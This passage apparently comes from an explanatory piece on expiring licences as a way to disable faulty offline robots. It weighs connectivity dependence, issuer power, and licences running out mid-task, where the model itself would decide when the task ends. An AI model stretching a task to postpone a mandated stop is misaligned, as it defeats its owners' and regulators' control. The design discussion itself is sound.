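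The main objection to lapsing licences is that they bring back the dependence on a connection that offline robots are meant to avoid. The owner of a robot with a daily licence must renew it every day by radio, memory stick or typed code. A flood or a war can make renewal impossible just when people need the robot most. Whoever issues the renewals also gains power over the owners, and could raise the price or stop issuing them for political reasons. US officials gave a similar reason for restricting foreign-made power inverters, which they feared foreign companies could switch off.

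A licence may also expire at a dangerous moment, for example while a robot is lifting someone out of a bath. The robot could finish its task before it stops, but then the model with the expired licence determines when the task is finished. An emergency override would let a person keep the robot running, though owners might use it to avoid installing repairs. The safest design is probably one where an expired licence only prevents the robot from leaving its charging dock, and where licences last long enough for owners to renew them at a routine service. With three-month licences, the faulty fleet would cause about 450 more accidents before the last robot stopped.
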